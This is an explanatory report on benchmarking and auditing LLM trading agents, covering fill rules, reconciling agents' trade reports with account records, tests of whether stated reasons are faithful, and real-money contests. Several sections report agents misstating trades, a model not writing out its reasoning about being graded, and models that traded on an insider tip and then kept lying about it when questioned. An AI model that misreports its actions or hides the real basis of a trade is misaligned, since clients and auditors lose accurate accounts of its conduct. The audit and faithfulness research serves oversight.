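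### How the fill rule changes the ranking

PACE kept its lead over TWAP under a stricter fill rule, but other rankings are less stable. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) gave 12 trading strategies the same artificial price paths and changed only how their orders filled. In five strategies, a language model rated each asset from −1 to 1, and ordinary code turned the ratings into trades. The other seven used conventional rules, such as buying and holding. The models didn't choose how to execute orders, so the experiment tests the benchmark rather than the models' trading skill.

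Under the "near-ideal" setting, every order filled completely and at once, at the closing price plus 2 basis points. The default setting delayed orders by one period and added a charge for volatility and a small one for impact. If the price had ranged over 2% during the period, a typical order paid about 22 basis points. The other four settings were harsher still. Xue ranked the strategies by Sharpe ratio and compared each ranking with the near-ideal one:

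| Setting | Delay in periods | Most an order could take of the period's volume | Spread | Rank agreement in a volatile market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 5% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Wide spread | 1 | 5% | 20 bp | 0.39 |
| Slow | 3 | 5% | 0 | 0.58 |
| Low volume limit | 1 | 1% | 0 | 0.27 |
| Harsh | 3 | 1% | 20 bp | 0.52 |

Rank agreement here is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Twelve strategies form 66 pairs, so a value of 0.21 means that about 40 pairs kept their order and about 26 swapped. In a calm market, agreement between the near-ideal and default rankings was 0.82, which means about six pairs swapped. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap slightly, at 0.00 to 0.52 for the volatile market and 0.48 to 0.94 for the calm one.

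With near-ideal fills in the volatile market, conventional strategies took the top five places, ahead of all five language models. One of those strategies allocated money at random. With default fills, the random strategy dropped to tenth place, every language model rose, and four of them entered the top five. The strategies' scores were too close to establish a winner in either ranking.

The instability was greatest in a very small test, with two assets and 12 decisions per run. In a slightly smaller group of 11 strategies, agreement in the volatile market rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.71 with three and 0.85 with ten, although those intervals also overlap. Rankings by total return changed less than rankings by Sharpe ratio, which depends on a measure of variability that can't be estimated precisely from 12 returns. When Xue ran the seven conventional strategies on real prices of exchange-traded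 funds and bitcoin, agreement was between 0.71 and 0.90.

Subtracting an estimated cost from each score can't correct such a ranking. A strategy's own fill rate and slippage explained less than 2% of the variation in how far its rank moved. The rank also depends on what happens to the other strategies, and a different fill changes the portfolio a model receives as input to its next decision. Xue therefore recommends rerunning the whole comparison under other assumptions.

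The experiments used TradeArena, a testing system that Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, had introduced earlier. In that work, a rule-based agent traded three artificial assets under three sets of execution rules:

| Execution | Fill rate | Slippage cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 96.5% | 271 | 48.6% |
| Realistic | 87.6% | 4,306 | 42.3% |
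| Slower, with tighter limits | 72.2% | 6,621 | 33.0% |

On five years of real prices for the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether, the agent returned 96.5% with ideal fills. The same decisions returned 13.6% with realistic fills, slightly less than the 14.3% from buying and holding under the same realistic rules. The gap is not a reliable estimate of real trading costs, because the agent traded weekly in some of the world's busiest markets, where such large costs would be surprising, and the realistic rules rejected 62 of its orders outright.

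### Markets that respond to the agent

Even with stricter fill rules, these tests don't let other traders exploit an agent. That matters for an even schedule such as TWAP, which is easy to predict. In *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025) trained a market maker (a dealer that continually offers to buy and sell, and profits from the spread) to trade against such a schedule.

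In the simulated order book, each event makes further events more likely, so an agent's purchases can set off more buying and push up the price. The TWAP agent bought or sold 300 shares in five minutes, about 5% of the market's normal volume. The market maker learned by trial and error and always had data on whether the TWAP agent was buying, selling or inactive.

The market maker's Sharpe ratio rose from 39.6 to 150.4 when the TWAP agent was buying, so the market maker had learned to profit from the purchases, but it fell from 38.2 to −5.0 when the TWAP agent was selling. Ratios as large as the positive ones arise only in a simulation. The TWAP agent's slippage was lower with the market maker than without it, falling from 7.05 basis points to 0.24 on purchases and from 10.36 to 2.31 on sales.

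A likely reason is that the added opponent was also an extra dealer, and another dealer offering shares makes buying cheaper, even if that dealer knows what the buyer will do. A fairer comparison would put the TWAP agent in the same market with a dealer that hadn't trained against it. Jafree and colleagues had an untrained version, but it was built for a market with far less trading, so they could compare the two only loosely. The experiment shows that a dealer can profit from a predictable agent without making the agent's trades more expensive, but a better-trained dealer might still raise the agent's costs.

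All such results depend on whether the simulated market behaves like a real one. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) built a simulator from two years of data on four US stocks that trade at around $30. The chance of each new order, cancellation or trade depends on the spread and on whether the waiting buy orders or the waiting sell orders total more shares. This basic version matched the stocks' typical volatility and most five-minute price changes, but it produced too few large changes. It also had two faults that would mislead anyone testing an agent.

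One fault was in the timing of events, which the basic version treated as independent arrivals. About a quarter of real events follow the previous one too quickly to be a reaction to it, and many of these come from fast traders racing to act on the same signal. A simulator without these races fills too many of the orders a strategy sends in response to a signal everyone can see. A language model that takes seconds to answer would lose any race measured in millionths of a second, so a test of such a model should assume faster traders have already taken the most obvious opportunities.

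The basic version's other fault was that large orders had no lasting impact on the market. Noble and colleagues added a memory of recent trades, so that sales become more likely after heavy buying. The price then rises more and more slowly during a large purchase and partly falls back afterwards, as it does in real markets.

A strategy that traded on price forecasts earned more the larger the position it could take, but only when the simulator ignored the effect of the strategy's own orders on prices. With that impact included, its profit leveled off or declined as the position limit rose. However, Noble and colleagues set the strength of the impact to match a theoretical curve, because public data don't identify the child orders of one trader. The simulator therefore reproduces the curve by design, and doesn't provide independent evidence of how much a particular order would cost. A broker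 with records of its own large orders could use them to set the strength instead.

### What published studies disclose

Most published tests of trading agents give too little detail for a reader to judge the fills. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of language models that trade. Trading costs were relevant to 14 of them, and none of the 14 met the review's minimum standard of quantifying commission and at least one other cost in every experiment. Seven gave partial information about costs and seven gave none. Xu and colleagues chose the studies to cover different designs, so these counts can't be generalized to the whole field. The larger review by Xia and colleagues similarly found that many studies didn't state their costs.

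Xu and colleagues did not separately count studies that state a fill rule, and a study can state its costs without stating one. For example, one study in their sample deducts 5 basis points per trade, but a reader can't tell from that figure whether an order for more shares than were available would have filled. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a replay test based on prediction markets, is more informative because it reports fill rates, which a table of profits alone would not show. An agent using the small model GPT-4.1 nano had a fill rate of 84.4%, compared with 98.6% for a simple price rule.

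Little of this research focuses on execution. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 trading systems built on language models. Finding trading signals was a core function of all 20, but executing orders was a core function of only three. Most of the evidence on execution came from backtests, replays or trial runs without real orders.

Studies also often omit whether the model's training data covered the test period. A language model trained on news from 2024 may have memorized which stocks rose that year, so a test on 2024 prices partly measures memory. Xu and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 studies for which this was relevant disclosed nothing about it. Hua and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents' gains fell once the test period moved past the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Memory is probably a smaller problem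 for execution than for stock picking, because a model is unlikely to have memorized the price of a Shenzhen stock at 10:42 on a particular morning. Shen and colleagues removed stock names and dates from the models' inputs, but they don't give a training cutoff for either model.

### What a sound benchmark must specify

A benchmark for execution agents should first define its fill rule: the price of each fill, the quantity available at that price, when a limit order counts as filled, and what happens to any unfilled remainder. The score should include unbought shares. Researchers can check the rule cheaply by sending small orders to a real market and comparing the fills. If the simulated orders average an E/Q of 0 and the real ones 0.5, the rule is too generous.

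Latency should include the time the model takes to respond. If a model takes 20 seconds, its order should trade at the quotes from 20 seconds after the data it used. The benchmark also has to fix the model version and reasoning setting, since a slower setting may produce better decisions that arrive too late.

To account for market impact, the benchmark should state each order's size as a share of the stock's trading volume and test several sizes. A replay is adequate when orders are too small to move the price, but larger orders need a simulator that reacts to the agent's trades, preferably one adjusted to match records of real parent orders.

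A test needs enough distinct orders to detect the difference it is measuring, and its statistics should group repeated runs of the same order and orders from the same day. If the difference between PACE and the best other method varies as much as the difference between PACE and TWAP, PACE's interval suggests that a test would need about 1,000 distinct orders for an 80% chance of detecting the reported gain of 0.65 basis points. At ten orders a day, that would take almost five months of market data.

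Those data should all come from after the training cutoff of the exact model tested. Outsiders usually have only the developer's word for the cutoff and can't verify it, so the safest data are prices recorded after the model's release. The next model may have trained on those prices, so a benchmark needs new orders every few months, and old scores aren't directly comparable with new ones.

Finally, researchers should rerun every method under at least one other plausible set of fill rules and publish how much the ranking changes. Shen and colleagues did this only in part. They report results under the stricter fill rule for PACE and TWAP, but not for the LSTM model. Among the methods that don't use a language model, the LSTM model came closest to PACE with DeepSeek, so readers can't tell whether PACE would still have beaten it under the stricter rule.

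## Audits that check an agent's reports against account records

An auditor can check whether a particular report from a client's agent was true, which a benchmark can't do. The method is reconciliation, the bookkeeping practice of comparing separate records of the same event. A trade leaves four records: the agent's report to the client, the order the agent sent, the broker's response, and the client's holdings before and after.

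### Four records of one trade

Suppose the client who wanted to sell 400 of 1,200 shares gets a report that the agent sold 400 at $49.97. The order log shows a limit order for 400 shares at that price. The broker's response shows that 250 shares sold and the rest of the order expired at the close. The account held 1,200 shares in the morning and 950 in the evening, and its cash rose by $12,492.50, not the $19,988 that a sale of 400 would have brought in.

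The order matches the report, and the broker's response matches the account. The agent therefore ordered the right quantity but probably described its order as if all of it had filled. Other mismatches suggest other faults:

| Report | Order | Fills | Change in holdings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold 400 | 400 | 250 | −250 | The agent reported an order as a completed trade |
| Sold 400 | 427 | 427 | −427 | The agent ordered one quantity and reported another |
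| Sold 400 | None | None | 0 | The agent reported a trade it never attempted |
| Sold 400 | 400 | 400 | −300 | The client or another agent bought 100 shares |

The report in the last row is true, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault. A stock split would also change the holdings without any trade.

An auditor who compares only net changes in holdings can miss some trading. If an agent buys 500 shares of a stock and sells 300, the client's holdings rise by 200. A report of "bought 200" matches that change, but the client paid the spread on 800 shares.

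### An audit of 13 models

*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reconciled the records of 13 language models that traded in simulated accounts. Each model started with one million yuan and could trade ten companies on Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market. It made three decisions a day for 82 trading days from March to June 2026, which came to 3,198 decisions across all models. For each decision, the model could read prices and news and place orders, and then had to report its trades and its reasons.

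The audit consisted of eight checks in three groups:

| Group | What the auditors checked |
|---|---|
| Execution records | Whether the agent filed a valid report |
| | Whether the quantities in the report matched the change in holdings |
| | Whether the quantities ordered matched it |
| | Whether the fills matched it |
| Evidence | Whether the cited sources supported the agent's claims |
| | Whether the report dealt with the important facts available at the time |
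| Account and consistency | Whether the agent stated its positions, costs, profits and cash correctly |
| | Whether the agent explained any change of view since its last trade in the same stock |

A program ran the four execution checks. For the other four, two of the researchers labeled the trades separately, and two outside financial analysts helped settle their disagreements. To check for missing facts, the annotators first listed the important facts without seeing the agent's report or whether it had bought or sold, which kept them from choosing facts to fit the trade.

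The two researchers gave the same label 95.8% of the time on average, but this average makes the consistency check look more reliable than it was. They judged nearly all pairs of trades consistent, so they would have agreed about 89% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.49 on this check, compared with about 0.9 or more on the other three. One researcher found 15 pairs only partly coherent, while the other found 77.

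An AI model could do much of this labeling. After seeing 12 worked examples, GPT-6 Pro matched the final human labels 93.8% of the time. That makes regular audits more practical, since few clients could pay analysts to read every report.

### What the audit found

The models traded at 1,070 of the decision points that the annotators labeled. At 781 of these (73%), at least one check found a gap, meaning a confirmed fault or something the auditors couldn't verify from the records. Of those 781 points, 751 had confirmed faults and 30 had only unverifiable items. Counting unverifiable items is harsh but sensible, because otherwise an agent could pass by filing no report.

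Execution-record gaps occurred at about 9% of the trading points, ranging from none for DeepSeek V3.1 to 25% for Qwen3 235B, so the 73% is not the share of reports that misstated a trade. Evidence gaps were far more common, occurring at 67% of the points (63% confirmed and 3% unverifiable). Agents had a problem with a citation about a third of the time and left out an important fact about half the time. For example, an agent might cite a company's rising revenue to justify a purchase but ignore large losses described in the same document.

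An omission like this matters to someone deciding whether to buy the stock, but it reveals little about how well the agent executed the purchase. The same check could cover execution if the annotators listed different facts, such as the spread, the number of shares on offer and the time left before the deadline.

The execution figures leave out some false reports because they cover only decision points with trades. At ten of the 40 points where Qwen3 235B traded, its report didn't match the account. The results for all 246 of its decisions imply about 50 more cases where it reported a trade but its holdings didn't change. An auditor who started from the list of completed trades would have missed most of this model's false reports, so an audit has to start from the reports as well as the account.

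An agent can also avoid errors by making few checkable statements. Claude Haiku 4.5 made checkable statements about its account in 97% of its trades, and 71 of the 173 statements that the auditors could settle were wrong. DeepSeek V3.1 made no errors of this kind, but it made checkable statements in only 12 of its 51 trades. GPT-5.2's record is more impressive because it made checkable statements in 122 of its 175 trades and also had no errors.

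Liu and colleagues later ran a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, on the same historical data, and it kept better records. They found no gaps in its execution records or account statements over 246 decisions, though 43% of its trading points had evidence gaps. This was a single run in a simulator that filled every valid order completely. Real accounts can also have partial fills, like the one in the example above, which give an agent more chances to misreport a trade.

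### Why returns did not reveal the faults

The models' returns gave almost no indication of how reliable their reports were:

| Model | Return | Execution-record gaps | Evidence gaps | Any gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 8.5% | 20.8% | 75.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.0% | 11.6% | 76.9% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.5% | 0% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
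| GPT-5.2 | −1.4% | 5.6% | 49.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | −1.9% | 25.0% | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Across the 12 models that traded, the correlation between return and the share of trading points with a gap, meaning that the agent's report, orders or fills disagreed with the account, was about 0.2. Models with more gaps did slightly better, but 12 models are too few to distinguish this from no relationship. Describing a purchase incorrectly does not change the profit the client earns if the stock rises. GPT-5.2 had the fewest gaps of the models that traded and lost money, while GLM 4.7 Flash had the second-highest return despite gaps at a fifth of its trading points.

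Liu and colleagues also replayed each account without the flagged trades, keeping the other trades' original times and target quantities as far as the account's cash and holdings allowed. Removing the 849 trades with evidence gaps raised the average return from 3.95% to 12.81%. The comparison doesn't show that clients would have earned almost nine percentage points more with the audit.

Removing the same number of purchases and sales at random raised the average return by 5.3 points, so about 60% of the gain came from trading less. The random results varied so much that the audit's gain fell within their usual range. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged trades were sales, and without them the accounts held some shares for longer. Removing 41 trades raised GPT-6 Sol's return from 4.9% to 38.3% and prevented 22 of its other orders from executing. Much of that increase came from one chip company's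 shares. Claude Opus 4.5's return fell from 10.8% to 2.0%.

The replay is also retrospective, so it keeps the agent's later choices fixed. A live agent blocked from making one trade would have seen a different account the next time and might have chosen differently. A fair test would block flagged trades while the agent was running and compare the result with that of an agent that traded freely.

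The study also does not test whether agents get good prices, because every order that met the account's rules filled immediately at the price in the latest market snapshot. When the researchers added slippage of 20 basis points to each trade, the average return fell from 3.95% to 1.86% but the audit labels stayed the same, so accurate reporting does not show that an agent traded well.

### Checking a trade before the agent sends it

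An auditor can catch some mistakes before they cost money. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) presents a benchmark that turns an AI model's advice into specific orders and tests them against fixed rules. Advice is admissible if it stays within the available cash and the list of permitted stocks, doesn't concentrate the portfolio too heavily, and avoids unnecessary fees. It must also be grounded, which here means it cites only facts supplied with the task.

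In one example, the client has $900 to invest and the broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000 or part of $1,000 in an order. The fee is $2.50 for one $900 order and $5 in total for two $450 orders. The checker rejects the split before using any market price. It also rejects orders below $250, on which the fee would be more than 1%.

On 24 deliberately awkward tasks, each run three times, GPT-5.5 gave admissible advice in 60% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 53%. GPT-5.5's failures were all arithmetic, with 29 costly splits and 18 orders that were too small. Opus mostly failed by giving no amounts. Explaining the rules in words barely helped, but supplying the fee calculations raised the scores to 100% and 99%. Many retail brokers charge no commission, so these fee mistakes wouldn't matter there. Even so, the result is a reason to give the arithmetic to ordinary software, which could also catch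 an agent that orders 427 shares when the correct number at the live price is 400.

The benchmark also measures stability, the overlap between the stocks a model recommends when given the same task repeatedly. One test program followed the rules in 95% of runs but had a stability of only 0.13, where 1 means identical recommendations. Another picked almost the same stocks as those in the benchmark's reference portfolio, but broke a rule in 42% of runs. Agreement with an expert's choices is therefore poor evidence that an order is sound.

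The checker is a fixed program, so anyone who reruns it on the same saved advice gets the same verdict, even though the model's advice may differ between runs. The rules don't cover spreads or slippage. Barbieri and colleagues suggest adding a limit on the spread, but that limit couldn't show whether waiting ten minutes would have produced a better price.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

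An auditor can ask an agent why it delayed a sale. If the agent answers that it waited because the spread was ten cents, the auditor can check the spread against recorded quotes, but checking that the spread caused the delay is much harder.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the factors that caused the decision and correctly describes how they interacted. By that standard, a plausible and factually accurate explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, the agent might have waited because a data request was slow, but cited the spread because it sounded like a good reason.

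Researchers test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the model mentions the hint when the hint changes its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier tests had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The exact figures depend on how researchers classify the answers, and different methods applied to the same cases produced rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

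Young also searched for keywords and found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Clients usually read the final answer, so an auditor should also see the reasoning if the model's provider makes it available.

An agent's written reasoning may also have little to do with its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether each written step was necessary to the answer. Fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, compared with 74% to 88% on five of six tasks for OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason. Anthropic reports that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 reflects its later behavior well. But it found that a stronger model, Mythos 5, doesn't always write out its reasoning about being graded, and that its reasoning text is harder to interpret.

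Another weakness of explanations given after a trade is that the agent may compose its reason only when asked. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose a secret number and reply only "done", and later asks for the number. If the model's randomness is turned off until the last answer, every run is identical up to that point. The answers can still differ, so the model can't have settled on a number beforehand. Reasoning that the agent wrote before sending the order is better evidence, although it too may not reflect the agent's actual reasons.

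An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the input and running the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this method. In one case, a model misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, apparently because two values were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 runs. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2.

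For the delayed sale, the auditor could run the agent 30 times on the recorded data and 30 times with the spread reduced to one cent. If the agent usually waits at the recorded spread and sells immediately at the smaller one, that supports the explanation. If it waits just as often in both, the spread probably wasn't the reason. The test shows how the model tends to behave but can't prove what caused one particular decision. It requires the same model version and everything the agent read at the time.

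### Agents that hid the basis of a trade

The best-known case of a trading agent giving a false reason comes from a simulation by Scheurer et al. (2023). As Shkolnikov describes it, GPT-4 played an investment manager under pressure to perform and received an inside tip about a company. It traded on the tip and then, without being told to lie, hid this from its manager.

Shkolnikov disputes that this shows an intention to deceive. The researchers supplied the role, the pressure and the tip, and changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model traded on the tip. The model also chose its words partly at random, so a single false answer doesn't show that it tended to lie. These are good objections to claims about the model's motives, but they matter less to an auditor, because the manager got a false account whatever the cause.

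Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, repeated the scenario with seven models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families, none of them among the strongest available. They ran each model alone and in teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a trade and the third made the decision and reported it. The results, averaged over several kinds of instructions and pressure, were:

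| | Traded on the tip | Traded on it, hid this and kept denying it when questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 35.4% of runs | 31.0% of runs |
| Teams | 68.2% of runs | 62.2% of runs |

Teams kept up the deception twice as often as single agents, mainly because they made the forbidden trade twice as often. Among the runs with such a trade, single agents maintained the lie in about 88% and teams in about 91%. In one example, the manager asked a Llama model whether it had known about a merger in advance. The model's private reasoning included a plan to deny it, and its reply attributed the purchase to market analysis.

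Training on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading, cut the teams' rate of sustained deception from 62% to 30%. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 is markedly more honest than earlier models when it works as an agent, but the example it gives is about reporting flawed code, so it is only indirect evidence about trading.

Reconciliation wouldn't have exposed any of these lies, because the agent said that it bought the shares, and the order, the fill and the holdings would all have matched its report. The evidence against it was the tip it received before the trade. An auditor who suspects that an agent's reasons are false therefore needs a record of what the agent read as well as what it did.

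### The records an auditor needs

A full audit of execution requires the records below. The last column names someone other than the agent who can hold a copy:

| Record | What it helps to establish | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| The client's instruction and its time | What the agent had to do, and the arrival price | Client |
| Everything the agent read, with times | What the agent knew when it acted | Logging service between the agent and its tools |
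| Model version, settings, reasoning and full output | Whether the auditor can repeat the decision | Model provider or logging service |
| Orders, changes and cancellations | What the agent tried to do | Broker |
| Broker's responses, fills and fees | What happened to each order | Broker |
| Holdings and cash before and after | What the client gained and gave up | Broker |
| Market quotes and trades | Which prices were available | Independent data supplier |
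| The report as the client first received it | What the agent claimed | Client |

FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that brokers consider keeping some of these records for the AI they use themselves, including instructions, outputs and which model version was in use when. The suggestion does not cover clients who connect an outside agent, so those clients have to arrange the logging.

Small technical details can change an auditor's conclusion. When Barbieri and colleagues first ran their benchmark, an output length limit cut off one model's answers, making them look like refusals to give advice. They raised the limit until every answer was complete, and they now record whether each run stopped early. A trading agent whose output is cut off might likewise appear to have decided against a trade.

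The agent must not be able to edit the only copy of any record. Many agents can write and delete files on the client's computer, so one could alter its log while correcting a mistake or tidying a folder, without intending to deceive anyone. The logging service should protect its copy with a password the agent doesn't have, and the broker should send trade confirmations directly to the client. If an outside firm runs the agent, the client or auditor needs a copy the firm can't change either. Cryptographic methods can make later changes to a log detectable.

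The broker's copy of the records begins when the order arrives, so it is not enough for a full audit. The broker also benefits when its fills look good, so the auditor should get market prices from another source.

Keeping these records takes storage space and care. Liu and colleagues archived 68,741 news records to judge 1,384 trades in ten stocks. A-Team Insight's *The Missing Audit Trail in Agentic Workflows* points out that detailed logs may contain personal information, so they need masking, access controls and rules on how long to keep them. Masking can remove names and account numbers, but an audit of execution still needs the exact times, prices and quantities. The client should also request the broker's routing details at least twice a year, because such requests have a six-month limit.

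## Observed performance of agents trading real money

An audit can establish what one agent did for one client. Researchers have also studied large groups of agents trading real money, mostly in crypto, where blockchains make many trades public. These agents pay real fees and trade against real counterparties, which a simulator can only imitate. But most of the studies report profits, which depend on both the choice of investment and the quality of execution, so they don't measure execution on its own.

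### Crypto agents and the people who bought their tokens

In May 2026, Yu and colleagues published a survey that began with about 1,900 AI-themed crypto projects. They kept the 1,035 that invested money or gave investment advice on open blockchains and advertised their use of AI. From these they picked ten to cover a range of strategies, favoring the largest projects. Three of the ten actively traded pooled money: Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena. Two followed passive strategies that earn interest or similar income, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Because the researchers picked the ten by hand, these counts can't be used to estimate how many of the other projects actively trade pooled money.

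They then measured results for a partly different group of 11 projects on the Solana blockchain. Each project had a treasury (a wallet holding its investments) and a token that the public could buy. By the end of February 2026, the treasuries had gained $34.3 million in total, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens had lost $191.7 million.

Both figures can be true because the treasuries and the token holders owned different things. A treasury's result depends on the assets it holds, but a token's price depends on what the next buyer will pay for it. Eliza's token reached a total value of $2.7 billion, while its treasury never held more than $23 million. Someone who bought at the peak paid over $100 for each dollar in the treasury, so even if the agent had doubled its money, the gain would have been less than 1% of the token's value. Results for four of the projects show how loosely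 the two were connected:

| Project | Treasury | Token holders together |
|---|---|---|
| Eliza | Gain | About −$4.5 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | Gain | About −$166 million |
| Zerebro | Gain | +$8.4 million |
| Truth Terminal | Loss | +$24.1 million |

Aiccelerate DAO accounts for most of the total loss, although it had only about 1% of the wallets. One of those wallets lost $56.7 million. The method treats any tokens that arrive in a wallet as a purchase at that day's price, so a founder who received tokens for free and kept them through the crash would appear to have lost a large sum. The total may therefore overstate how much money people lost. Still, 62% of wallets lost money, and the median result was zero or negative for every project.

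The treasuries' gains are similarly uncertain because the method also counts tokens that leave a wallet as sold, even if nobody paid for them. Eliza's treasury held only about $139,000 in November 2025, so most of its gain probably comes from tokens that had already left it.

Neither figure measures execution, because Yu and colleagues worked from daily balances and valued every purchase at the day's median price. If an agent paid $1.10 for a token on a day when the median was $1.00, their calculation uses $1.00 and omits the overpayment. It also misses any purchase that the agent reversed on the same day. The blockchain records individual trades, so a researcher could compare the price of each trade with the market price just before it.

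Two of the three authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third works at Ava Labs, which develops a blockchain. The results are unfavorable to their industry, so their affiliations matter more for how they interpret the losses, which they attribute to an immature market rather than to a flaw in the idea of selling tokens in trading agents.

### What a public wallet doesn't show

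Four of the ten projects had public wallets. The most important finding for a client is that Yu and colleagues couldn't confirm for any of these four that software had made the trades without human help. Any given trade could have come from a language model, a simple program or the project's founder using a phone.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular agent is able to trade. ElizaOS, the open-source framework behind Eliza, can't trade on a blockchain unless a developer adds an optional component, and the public can't see which components an agent uses. The team behind Virtuals Protocol, a platform where developers had launched more than 17,000 agents, said in an interview that few of the agents had advanced execution abilities. This evidence comes from interviews with two teams, not a survey of developers, but both teams had an interest in making their agents sound capable, which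 makes their statements about these limits more credible.

If a person steps in for the difficult trades, the wallet's record combines the person's trades with the software's. A new client who receives only the software may get much worse fills. Checking the record against the blockchain can't reveal the person's involvement, because every trade in the record took place. To rule out such involvement, a client would need evidence that ties each order to a particular program.

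### Alpha Arena

The startup Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a public contest in which language models trade real money. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1's own report, describes the first season. Six models each received $10,000 and the same instructions. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and let a trader take a position several times larger than the account. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices and other market figures for six cryptocurrencies, but no news, and decided whether to open, hold or close a position.

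The season lasted about 17 days and ended on 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

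Together the models lost 30% of the money. These balances reveal almost nothing about execution, which is easier to measure from the records that Nof1 published alongside them. In one example, Claude decided to buy 0.62 bitcoin when the latest midpoint in its data was $107,982.50. The account paid $108,026 per bitcoin, so the slippage was $43.50 per bitcoin, or 4 basis points. Part of that may be due to price movement while the model was generating its answer, but the client bears that cost too. Repeating this subtraction for every trade would measure each model's execution with real money.

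Fees probably cost more than slippage on that trade. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fee of 0.09% for opening and closing a position on the same exchange, Hyperliquid. At that rate, the fee on the $67,000 position would be about $60, or 0.6% of the client's money, because the position was 6.5 times the size of the account.

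In early trial runs, fees dominated the results because the models traded too often for tiny gains. Nof1 then changed the instructions to require a plan for closing each position and to encourage fewer, larger trades, so the final results reflect the company's instructions as well as the models. The format of the data also affected the models. When an early version listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though the instructions specified the order.

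A second set of contests, called Season 1.5, ended in December 2025. A Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks in four contests, with $10,000 per model in each contest. They lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests and gained 12% on average, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. The other seven models therefore had two profitable results between them.

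The models also traded at very different rates. In the contest where each model received information about its rivals' performance, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. If each trade were worth $5,000 and cost 5 basis points in fees and spread, Grok would have paid $395 and Qwen $3,545, more than a third of its starting money. Average slippage per trade could be the same for both models despite this difference, so a client also needs to know the total cost.

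### How little a few accounts can show

The first season also shows how quickly the rankings could change. Claude's account rose 20% in less than 16 hours, and by early on 20 October it was 23% above its starting value. Qwen later won the season with a smaller gain, while Claude finished down 42%.

If an account with this much borrowing typically moves by 10% a day, its return over 17 days has a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points, even when the model has no skill. If six equally skilled models traded independently, the best would finish about 52 points above their average by luck alone, which is about how far above the average Qwen finished. The 10% is an assumption, and the accounts weren't independent because they traded the same few coins, but the result gives no reason to think that Qwen was the better trader. Nobody could detect a difference of a few basis points in execution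 from such returns.

Nof1 acknowledges that the sample was small and the season short, and reports that rankings varied between its trial runs. It also has a commercial interest in the contest's publicity, because its main business is a system for building trading agents. In May 2026 it was preparing a second season with more data and tools for the models. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article from 27 November, still counted only the first two sets of contests.

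ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 AI trading contests. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model was profitable in only two. Running more contests therefore helps in judging these agents only if the results include the models that lost money.

### Thousands of agents on one platform

Firms that run trading platforms can observe far more agents. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two platforms that their own company built. On the first, 3,505 accounts traded 12 highly speculative tokens for 21 days in early 2026. Users funded the accounts with ether, a major cryptocurrency, and all the agents ran on the same Qwen model.

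Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. Every trade cost 2.3% in fees, so buying and selling with the whole balance 15 times would have halved the account even if prices hadn't changed. As a group, users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, which suggests that the larger accounts lost much less or traded less.

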